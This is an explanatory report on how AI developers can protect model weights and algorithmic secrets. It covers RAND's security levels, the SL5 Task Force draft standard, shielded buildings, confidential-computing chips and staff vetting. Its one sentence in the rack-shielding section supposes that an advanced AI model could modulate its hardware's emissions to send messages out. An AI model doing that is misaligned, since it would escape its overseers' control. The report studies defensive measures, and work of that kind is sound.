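# Which security work AI developers must start first: long lead times, quick wins and the order between them

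## What needs protecting, from whom, and why does the order of work matter?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold things that criminals, competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. Much of the work of guarding them is familiar from other industries, such as access controls, background checks, guarded buildings and careful handling of software. But some of this work takes much longer than the rest. A company can move its staff to hardware security keys within weeks, while a building that resists electronic eavesdropping takes years to plan and construct. A developer that waits until it clearly needs such a building will not have it in time, so the order in which it starts its security work determines which protections it can have by a given date.

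### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers that holds the model's abilities. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND explained why thieves would want this file. Building a comparable model from scratch takes vast computing power, training data and good methods. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who copies the weights can skip all of that. To run the model, the thief still needs its architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief can also strip out the safety training, as Lisa Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centers and weights.

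Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. A rival that already has computing power and data can use them to build better models, though the secrets alone do not give a thief a working model. Thiergart adds that they let an attacker plan better-informed sabotage. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists the incident among the industry's lapses.

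Model weights and algorithmic secrets differ most in size. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a defender can watch for a transfer that large or restrict it. On a connection capped at one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to transfer, while a page of notes takes a fraction of a second. Thiergart describes some algorithmic secrets as "a couple lines of code", and RAND observes that an engineer can carry an architecture out in their head.

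Fewer people also need full access to the weights than need to know the methods. Most work with a model does not require reading the whole file of weights, so a developer can put software in between that lets staff use the model without being able to copy it. But researchers and engineers cannot improve a method without knowing what it is. RAND limited its 2024 study to weights partly because it judged them easier to defend than methods.

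### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the money, skill, people and existing access behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand attacks of that class. The classes describe operations rather than organizations, so an intelligence service's routine operation can fall in OC4 while its government's highest-priority operation falls in OC5.

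*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale of that top class as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. The table gives one attacker for each class and a few of the measures added at each level.

| Attacker class | An example | Level | Some measures that come in here |
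|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | A professional hacker working alone, with moderate effort | SL2 | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee | SL3 | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, sign-off by more than one person, an insider threat program |
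| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | An intelligence agency on one of its routine operations | SL4 | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect data even during processing |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A state program with 1,000 experts and $1 billion | SL5 | A network with no outside connections, buildings to the standards of US intelligence facilities |

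Each level includes the controls of those below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 is bigger than it looks, because SL2 leaves out insiders altogether, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level. From SL4 upward, the attacker is a state. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 operations are rare even for them. Protection is also less certain at the top of the scale. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas Thiergart and colleagues say only that SL5 could "plausibly" do so.

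These levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which attackers could realistically use the method it guards against, and adjusted the assignments after further rounds of consultation. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and feasible only for states.

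The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and much less about OC4 and OC5. They differed widely on side-channel attacks, such as reading secrets from the signals that equipment gives off, and on how freely states can use zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. This complicates planning, because shielded buildings and other slow, expensive protections are meant for the threats on which the experts agree least. RAND suspects that its scores are too low, since national security experts told its researchers that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

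### Where leading developers stand

The newest estimate puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Two people familiar with security reviews of the companies gave that rating to the *Financial Times*, which reported it on December 4, 2026 (summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has since looked into security at both companies, said on the record that they are "not even fully" at SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the same assessments place both companies below SL3.

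Anthropic disputed how the report characterized the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, but it weakens the main point less, because Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report treats sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no leading developer meets that bar.

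Earlier estimates are consistent with this. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few advanced ones starting on parts of SL4 and some others much further behind. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3. It also credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with progress toward another, limiting how fast data can leave. Anthropic enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. Google DeepMind has a stated target but no public rating. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, describes a commitment to "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

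These are all outside judgments or guesses by different people with different access, so they cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. Still, no estimate has a leading developer moving up much more than one level in the year and a half after May 2025, and leading developers have yet to reach the two levels that deal with states.

### Lead times and start dates

Planners use a few terms to schedule jobs of different lengths. Suppose a householder will inherit some valuable jewelry on December 1 and wants to keep it in a safe in the bedroom wall. December 1 is the need date, the date by which the asset must be protected. A builder needs six weeks to reinforce the wall. The safe's maker then needs another four, because the safe is cut to fit the finished opening.

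A job's lead time is the time from the decision to start it until its protection is in force. The latest start date is the need date minus the lead time of the job and of everything that must follow it. For the wall, that is September 22, ten weeks before December 1, so a householder who first calls the builder in November won't have a safe for the jewelry in time.

A new lock on the front door takes an afternoon to fit. It is a quick win, which for a company means a measure that existing staff and equipment can put in force within weeks or a few months. A latest start date shows how long a job *can* wait, but it is not a reason to wait. The householder could leave the lock until November 30 and still meet the need date, but the house would go without the lock's protection until then.

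Another problem for AI developers is that nobody knows the need date. Thiergart and colleagues tie it mainly to when a developer comes close to fully automating AI research, because a stolen model could then speed up a rival's entire program. They cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, who said AI able to build its own successor "may be only 1–2 years away". If the need date comes a year earlier, so does every latest start date, and some may already have passed.

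### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force has organized its work around this problem. It is a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 under the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. It had around 40 members in May 2025. By March 2026 its technical track alone had 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI developers, government security specialists and staff from companies that run data centers. A separate executive track includes senior decision-makers, some of them from chip suppliers and government. The acknowledgments in its draft standard include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the document.

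The draft appeared in March 2026 as version 0.1. It covers only work with long lead times, such as constructing facilities, procuring hardware and building up an organization's own capabilities, because nobody can add these at short notice once the need is urgent. It is a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security controls, and sets out what SL5 requires beyond that catalog. SL5 also requires many other controls, which the Task Force has left for later versions to cover in detail.

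The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to, a goal it calls "optionality". It does not ask them to operate at SL5 today. An earlier statement of the mission, on the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave the time as "3-6 months". As with a financial option, where a buyer pays a modest sum now for the right to make a large purchase later, developers would do the slow work now so that they could switch to SL5 later. The switch would involve cutting the research network off from the internet and tightly limiting who may do what. Because this would slow research and might rule out serving customers from the same systems, a company in a race has reason to put it off. Thiergart asked whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

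A developer that needs SL5 on January 1, 2029 has to decide by July 1, 2028, and by then the buildings and suitable chips must already exist or be within six months of completion. In December 2026, that decision is about nineteen months away. The scheme also assumes that the developer can foresee the need six months ahead, which is hard when the companies' own forecasts are this imprecise. The slow work costs money even if the developer never switches to SL5. The institute thinks that, on the present path, automated AI research will likely arrive before SL5 does.

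### Two disputes about order

People who accept all of this still disagree about what should come first, including whether to prioritize model weights or algorithmic secrets. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, and defenders know more about how to guard them. But a secret that leaks today can go into the models a rival trains next year, and later protection can't undo the leak. In 2026 RAND added a parallel scale for such secrets, the insight security levels. The choice also affects construction, because in the Task Force's draft the building rules for a site depend partly on whether the developer wants to protect only weights and encryption keys or algorithmic secrets too.

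The other dispute is about whether to design security into new clusters, the large groups of linked AI chips on which a developer trains and runs models, or to retrofit the research environments that staff already use. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a 2025 report on data-center security, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could end up as "essentially stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the level required. He and his co-authors thought that even the most advanced sites then under construction were probably vulnerable. But a new cluster protects nothing until it is running, and in the meantime the models, the secrets and the people who know them remain in the old environment.

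## Why do secure buildings and secure chips take years?

Secure buildings and chips take years partly because much of their protection is built in and hard to change later. Builders cover radio shielding with finished walls, and designers settle a chip's circuits before manufacturing starts. A developer that asks for more protection after that has to open up the walls or wait for a later generation of chips.

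### Red Zones and Black Zones

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues divide each site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is a hardened area where staff and machines may store or process protected models and secrets. A Black Zone has no network path to those models and secrets. Both can be in the same building, such as a data hall next to ordinary offices, as long as nothing connects their networks. Every computer that can reach the protected information has to be in a Red Zone, including researchers' terminals in a city office far from the data center. A developer therefore needs secure rooms where its staff work as well as where its chips run.

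The draft adapts for companies a subset of the building rules in ICD 705, the directive US agencies follow when they construct SCIFs (the rooms and buildings where they handle their most sensitive intelligence). The developer's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building in place of the usual government official, and the company's own vetting replaces government clearances.

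Some of the requirements affect the choice of land. The draft calls for layers of protection around a Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, so that guards have a good chance of detecting intruders before they reach it. Guards must also respond to an alarm within 5 minutes, or within 15 if staff lock the sensitive material in approved containers. A running cluster can't be locked in a container, so the 5-minute limit probably applies to a data hall, and the guards need a post nearby.

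The walls, floor and ceiling of the Red Zone form one barrier without gaps. Ducts, power lines and fire-suppression pipes have to pass through this barrier without weakening it. This is harder in an AI data center than in an office, because the machines need far more power and cooling. Engineers have to know where each opening will go before builders put up the walls.

The walls must also prevent people outside from overhearing conversations. The draft specifies Sound Group 3 or 4, which correspond to 45 and 50 on the Sound Transmission Class scale that builders use for walls. At 45, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't make out the words. Adamo Security, which works on SCIF projects, says rooms with speakerphones or video calls require 50 and other rooms require at least 45. Heavier walls generally block more sound, so the choice of rating can affect the structure needed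 to support them.

Windows are not allowed unless a safety code requires one, in which case it must not open and must block radio and optical signals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the RAND study that introduced the insight security levels, is more lenient at the fourth of its five levels. A company at that level can keep its windows and inject noise into them, which makes it harder to pick up speech from the vibrations of the glass.

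### Shielding, doors and cables

Eavesdroppers can sometimes work out secrets such as encryption keys from the radio waves that electronics give off, or from small changes in the current they draw. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, says today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. Independent researchers find it hard to check how well the hardware is defended because chip makers keep their designs private.

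The next group of requirements is based on TEMPEST, the US standards against this kind of eavesdropping. A Red Zone must be fully enclosed in radio shielding. It needs its own power-conditioning equipment, so that nobody can infer what the machines are doing from the power line outside. Everything inside must use wired connections. The draft says that builders should build these measures in from the start as far as practicable.

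Even the paperwork depends on doing things in the right order. Adamo Security's *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project* advises builders to photograph the radio-blocking foil on the walls before the finished wall covers it, because the photographs are part of the documentation for accreditation.

The machines that handle weights need a second layer of shielding. They stand in weight enclaves, small isolated parts of the secure network in which only approved, signed code can touch the weights. The draft requires shielded racks there that reduce signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, a range that includes Wi-Fi and mobile phone signals. Decibels are a logarithmic measure:

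reduction in decibels = 10 × log₁₀ (power inside ÷ power outside)

A reduction of 100 decibels means that if the equipment gives off one watt, a ten-billionth of a watt escapes. The rack still has to let in electricity, cooling and data cables without opening a gap that signals can leak through.

Thiergart and colleagues give reasons for shielding the racks as well as the building. Shielded racks still help if the outer shield fails, and they separate machines on the site from one another. An advanced AI model could also vary the signals from its own hardware to send messages out. The draft doesn't settle whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether an enclave should be isolated by rack, room or building. The answers affect the floor plan, so a developer designing a site now has to guess or leave space for the strictest version.

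Entrances also need space, because each way in or out of a Red Zone must have a mantrap, a small chamber between two doors that cannot both open at once. The mantrap must have identity checks and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. Cables that run from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone must go through a protected distribution system of hardened pipes with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft extends it to encrypted traffic. Two secure buildings on one campus therefore need a protected duct between them, which is easiest to lay while the ground is still open.

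### How long the building work takes

Thiergart and colleagues give no durations for any of this. Adamo Security says that, in its experience, it is "very rare to see even the smallest project" finish in under six months, counting bids, government approval, permits, construction, accreditation and the move. That is one company's experience, and the smallest SCIF projects have little in common with a hall full of AI chips. For the isolated, hardened sites at the top of RAND's insight scale, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that specialized construction, accreditation and coordination with the government can take years.

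Ordinary data centers can go up much faster. Elon Musk's xAI says it built its first large cluster in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, inside an existing factory. Work on a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and its first buildings were running by September 2025, about fifteen months later. So a developer with enough money and urgency can build a large commercial data center in a year or so. A secure one takes years longer because of design, approvals and testing that a bigger construction crew cannot speed up much.

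Government approval is one source of delay. A company that wants official accreditation for a SCIF needs a government sponsor, usually through a classified contract, and an official's consent before construction starts. Adamo Security describes building without that consent as "on risk", because the government then has no obligation to accredit the facility, even if it meets every standard. A developer that expects to want accreditation later should therefore seek consent before it builds. The SL5 draft avoids the wait by letting companies certify their own buildings, but it lists as an open question whether private certification gives meaningful assurance.

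Two shortcuts could give researchers secure offices sooner, but neither provides a data hall with enough power for a large cluster. One is to use prefabricated SCIFs, which a company can place on any site with a foundation pad and a power supply, according to Foerschler, an engineer writing for the Society of American Military Engineers. The other is to re-accredit a former SCIF. Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited* puts the average time at two months, depending on the accrediting official's caseload.

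Developers have no finished example of a secure data hall to copy. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* states that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. In it, Sella Nevo, who was also lead author on RAND's 2024 study of weights, proposes that the US government begin with a feasibility study and then build a small pilot site. The pilot could run models but not train large ones from scratch, and it could serve as an emergency home for a model that turns out to be critical after training. Full construction would begin only after the pilot and would cost tens of billions of dollars. Doing the steps in sequence reduces the risk of an expensive mistake, but the project then takes as long as all three steps combined.

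Builders also have no settled standard to work from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used standards and found that, outside classified settings, they rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft for AI data centers, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), but it covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort. Thiergart and colleagues think that SL5 may in general call for an updated ICD 705, with additions for AI data centers. The rules may therefore change before a company that starts construction today finishes.

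### What a secure chip has to do

An AI chip, or accelerator, shares a server with an ordinary processor, the host, which sends it data and instructions. On a normal server, an intruder who controls the host can access what the accelerator holds, including the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware that protects data even while the chip is working on it. The SL5 draft requires the features below, described in the order a server uses them.

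When the accelerator powers on, it checks its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A root of trust, a protected part of the chip that holds a secret key installed at the factory, accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA fuses this key into the silicon of its chips. The firmware runs all the other protections, so an attacker who could replace it could switch them off.

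The accelerator then has to prove to a distant computer that it is genuine and correctly set up, a step known as attestation. It signs a report on its identity and firmware, which the distant computer compares with a record of what a sound system looks like. If they match, the distant computer sends the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA says this typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down each request to the model. The SL5 draft calls for continuous checks, with logs that reveal any tampering.

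Once the weights are in the accelerator's memory, the host must not be able to read them. The draft requires the accelerator itself to enforce this, so that even an intruder with full control of the host cannot change the rule. The accelerator must block the host's access to that memory before decrypting incoming data, and encrypt any results before restoring access.

Large models run on many accelerators, and the links between them carry sensitive data. The accelerators must therefore authenticate one another and then encrypt those links, without relying on the host for either step.

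Physical attacks are still possible because a chip has to work on unencrypted data, and someone who opens it might read secrets from its cores or memory. Tamper protection detects such an attempt and may erase the data. Tamper protection has to begin at the factory, because an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses every other defense.

### What NVIDIA's chips offer

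NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper generation of accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in Hopper's H100 chip, which encrypts neither its memory nor its direct links to other chips. Because the links are unencrypted, a secure transfer between H100s has to go through the host. The paper also reports that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts these links.

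Blackwell still falls short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues point out that SL5 requires the accelerator to control its memory isolation and code checks, but Blackwell's depend on a protected environment in the host's processor. In NVIDIA's documentation, Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that confidential computing on both Hopper and Blackwell works only with Intel or AMD processors that have particular security features. A flaw in one of those processors could therefore expose the accelerator.

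The draft also notes that commercial suppliers do not promise to stop physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe link encryption that protects against an attacker who taps the connection between processor and accelerator, but SL5 also has to account for an attacker who opens the chip.

Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, but the chips were hard to test because no cloud company yet offered them in that configuration. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are unencrypted in memory in both generations, with access controls to keep unauthorized code from reading them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the weights are protected the whole time they are in the chip's memory, which could mean encryption or access controls.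 The difference matters most against physical attackers, because access controls do little once someone can read the memory directly. The question is hard for outsiders to settle because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, reports, the system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, closes part of the gap. It extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that it encrypts every connection between them. That meets much of the draft's requirement for encrypted links. The accelerators probably still depend on the host for their isolation, because in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative credits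 the rack-wide protection to a feature of the Vera processor. NVIDIA makes that processor itself, so customers have one fewer supplier to trust.

### Two ways to stop approved code from leaking weights

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues raise another problem, which signed code does not solve by itself. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. Suppose one approved kernel copies a block of memory, another rearranges numbers and a third sends results to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but an intruder who controls the host could run them in an unusual order to send out the weights piece by piece. They call this a composition attack and find that current chips lack a mechanism to prevent it.

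Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for a type of AI accelerator, could address both the host dependence and the composition attack. It removes the host's processor from the parts of the system that have to be trustworthy. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that kernels run in an approved sequence. However, other chip makers would have to build something similar into their own products, so a developer that wants this protection depends on its supplier's plans.

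The alternative is to combine many small kernels into a few large, fused ones. The developer verifies that none of these can leak data, alone or in combination, and allows nothing else to run. An intruder then has fewer pieces to rearrange. The developer's own engineers can do this without waiting for a chip maker to redesign anything.

Fused kernels take engineering work, since the developer has to repeat the checks whenever it changes the code. The draft lists as an open question whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and research into how models work. Fusing kernels also adds no tamper protection, and on Blackwell the check that only approved kernels run would still depend on the host's processor. It is useful to start fusing kernels now, but a developer that needs SL5 will still need better chips.

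### Why buyers have to ask before tapeout

After tapeout, when designers send a finished chip design to the factory, firmware updates can change how the chip uses its circuits but cannot add a protected key store or an encryption engine that the designers left out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to state their security requirements while the chip's architecture can still change. They write that such features take years to develop and that buyers cannot gain influence over a product plan retroactively.

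Other companies' products add to the delay. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a faster way to encrypt traffic between host and accelerator, which avoids copying data through a shared area of memory. The processor, the accelerator and any switch between them must all support it, so one late supplier can delay the feature for everyone.

According to NVIDIA's records, the company published its first white paper on confidential computing for Hopper in July 2023, as an early-access release. General access followed in February 2024 and the Blackwell update in August 2025. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that a month after that update, no cloud company offered Blackwell's B100 chips with the protections switched on. A customer who wanted encrypted links between chips when the Hopper paper came out waited more than two years, even though NVIDIA had already chosen to build the feature.

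A simple accelerator can be quicker. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the company's first AI chip went from design to deployment in its data centers in 15 months. That chip ran models but did not train them, and it had none of the protections that SL5 requires.

A new chip feature can take more than a year to reach customers, even though NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, speaks of an "annual cadence" of new generations. Chip makers work on several generations at once, and the next ones may already be too far along to change. If a design takes three years from architecture to volume delivery, a feature included in a design begun in January 2027 would reach customers in January 2030, too late for the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question.

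The Foundation for American Innovation notes that few companies make these chips, which further weakens the buyer's position. Several developers asking for the same features may have more success than one. Nevo recommends that the US government pay to move anti-tamper technology into ordinary chip design, and points out that the government has kept some of this technology to itself because it is sensitive. Using that technology in ordinary chips would require permission as much as money.

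Under the draft, developers test a sample of the accelerators after delivery and before accepting them, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. They also inspect critical hardware for tampering and counterfeit parts, using methods that include X-rays.

### Encryptors between sites

Secure sites that exchange data need network encryptors, which encrypt traffic as it leaves one building and decrypt it at the next. The draft requires at least two in a row on each connection, from different makers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each needs certification at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment.

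To get a certificate, the maker sends its product to an accredited laboratory for testing, and a joint US and Canadian government program then reviews the results. The process commonly takes more than a year. A developer can avoid most of the wait by buying products that are already certified, but it has to find suitable ones from two makers. If it needs a new or faster device, it has to wait for the maker to get that device certified.

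Government contractors can also use encryptors that the US National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard, called Type 1. These are the draft's first choice if the government cooperates, but it leaves open whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against the strongest attackers. A developer should decide whether Level 3 is enough before designing the connection, because getting Type 1 devices depends on an agreement with the government.

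### Lead times compared

The durations below come from projects of very different sizes and give only a rough idea of how long each kind of work takes.

| Item | Duration | What sets it | Does money shorten it? | Last moment to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and accrediting a SCIF | Adamo Security: rarely under six months, even for the smallest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues: possibly years for isolated, hardened sites | Approvals, permits, specialized construction, accreditation | Partly. Prefabricated rooms help, but officials still have to review them | Before construction starts |
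| Building a large AI data center | 122 days inside an existing factory (Memphis, 2024); about 15 months to the first buildings (Abilene, 2024–2025) | Power, construction, delivery of equipment | Yes, considerably | Before engineers fix the layout and the routes for power and cooling |
| Taking an accelerator from architecture to volume delivery | 15 months to first use for Google's simple early chip; years for new security features | Design, testing, manufacture, support from other suppliers | Only a little once the design is under way | While the architecture is open, well before tapeout |
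| FIPS 140-3 validation of an encryptor | Commonly more than a year | Laboratory tests and government review | Not the review, but a developer can buy a certified product | Before ordering the network equipment |

Extra money speeds up the data center most and the chip least. A developer can pay builders to work nights, but it can't pay to have its requirements added to a chip design that has already gone to the factory. The chip request also takes little work to start, since the first steps are to list the requirements and talk to the supplier. There is therefore little reason to delay it, even for a developer that hasn't yet decided whether it will want SL5.

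### Are the expensive physical measures necessary?

Experts disagree about how much of the building work is worth doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 workshop participants and conducted eight interviews. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded rooms and defenses against leaking signals were necessary or worth the cost. Those with backgrounds in intelligence mostly considered these measures essential for defending against states.

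The skeptics can point to easier ways in. Participants in the same study rated human methods, such as recruiting an insider, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. A spy who can get information from an engineer doesn't need to pick up signals with an antenna outside, so a company with a limited budget might do better to spend it on staff security first. If the network is well defended and the staff are careful, though, a state will look for another route, and shielding closes one. The lack of public cases doesn't settle the matter, because states keep such operations secret.

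The study is too small to show which group is right. Three participants listed hardware security as an area of expertise and only one listed attacks by radio. The study also found that the wider argument over costly measures was mostly about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular organization. People on both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and expensive.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement by recording the signals outside a building with a working cluster and testing whether they reveal keys or other secrets. Nevo proposes government test sites for this kind of analysis. Until there are results, a developer can leave space for shielded racks to buy later and route pipes and cables so that a stricter design remains possible. Shielding in the walls is harder to postpone because it goes in before the builders finish them, so a developer that is building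 now has to decide on it while the experts still disagree.

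## How long does it take to vet staff and change how researchers work?

Shielded walls don't stop someone who has a pass to the building, so a developer also has to decide whom to trust with its models and secrets, and those people have to work in ways that don't leak them. Vetting one person thoroughly takes months, and vetting hundreds takes longer because investigators can handle only so many cases at once. Changing how people work may take years, and no inspector can certify that the change is complete.

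### Five sensitivity levels

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign every job at a developer to one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it gives to protected models and critical security systems. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate jobs, and level 5 covers weight custodians, who handle the model weights. The developer reviews each job's level once a year and whenever the job's duties change.

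Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86". The US government's SF-86, the form for clearance applicants, covers topics including past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The company then checks the answers against sources a private business can lawfully use. Staff at higher levels face more monitoring and obligations.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the person agrees to |
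|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Private SF-86, periodic criminal-record checks, audits of computer accounts | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Telling the company about travel, getting a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

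The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1, every 13 months at level 5, and at intervals between those two for the other levels. It screens someone earlier if they move to a more sensitive job or if monitoring finds a warning sign.

Vetting can miss untrustworthy people, so the draft also limits what anyone can do alone. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve critical operations on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act without the other. Two authorized people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone who isn't level 5 staff, including level 4 staff and outside contractors, needs a level 5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do.

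Because of the escort rule, a developer could need hundreds of people vetted at level 5, the strictest level, even though the draft describes it as a level for custodians. Researchers' terminals for the protected network are also in Red Zones, so anyone who uses one needs either level 5 vetting or a constant escort. Escorting a repair technician is practical, but escorting a whole research team every day is not.

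### What a private employer cannot check

Government investigators can search intelligence and law-enforcement files that companies cannot see. A company might learn that an applicant has debts and relatives abroad, but it usually cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached those relatives. Federal law also bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, which some US intelligence agencies use on their staff.

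State law also limits vetting. Most leading developers are based in California. Employers there that buy a background report from an outside investigator must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A developer could avoid some of these requirements by using its own investigators, but other privacy and employment laws would still apply.

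About 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to an estimate cited in a Just Security article. A US company may struggle to confirm their foreign records, and asking a rival state's authorities could show that state whom to approach. The article recommends judging people by their conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there, instead of excluding them by nationality. A foreign researcher may also need an export license for a few jobs. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

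Government help could fill some of these gaps. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may, but need not, include "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive findings to themselves and give the company only a recommendation about access, which would reduce the conflict with California's disclosure rules.

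Full government clearances would be more thorough than private vetting, but a company normally needs a classified contract before its staff can apply, and with rare exceptions only US citizens are eligible. Thiergart and colleagues list whether private vetting can be enough for SL5 as an open question. A developer that expects to need the government's help with vetting has reason to ask early, because new contracts or legal powers would have to be in place before the first person could be vetted.

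### How long a US clearance takes

US security clearances give the best public evidence on how long deep vetting takes. The applicant and employer first submit the forms (initiation), investigators then check the answers (investigation), and an official decides whether the findings justify access (adjudication). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most US background investigations, and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports the agency's latest average processing times for company staff.

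| First clearance for company staff | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |

More than half of the time passes after the investigation has ended, so faster investigations alone would leave most of the wait in place.

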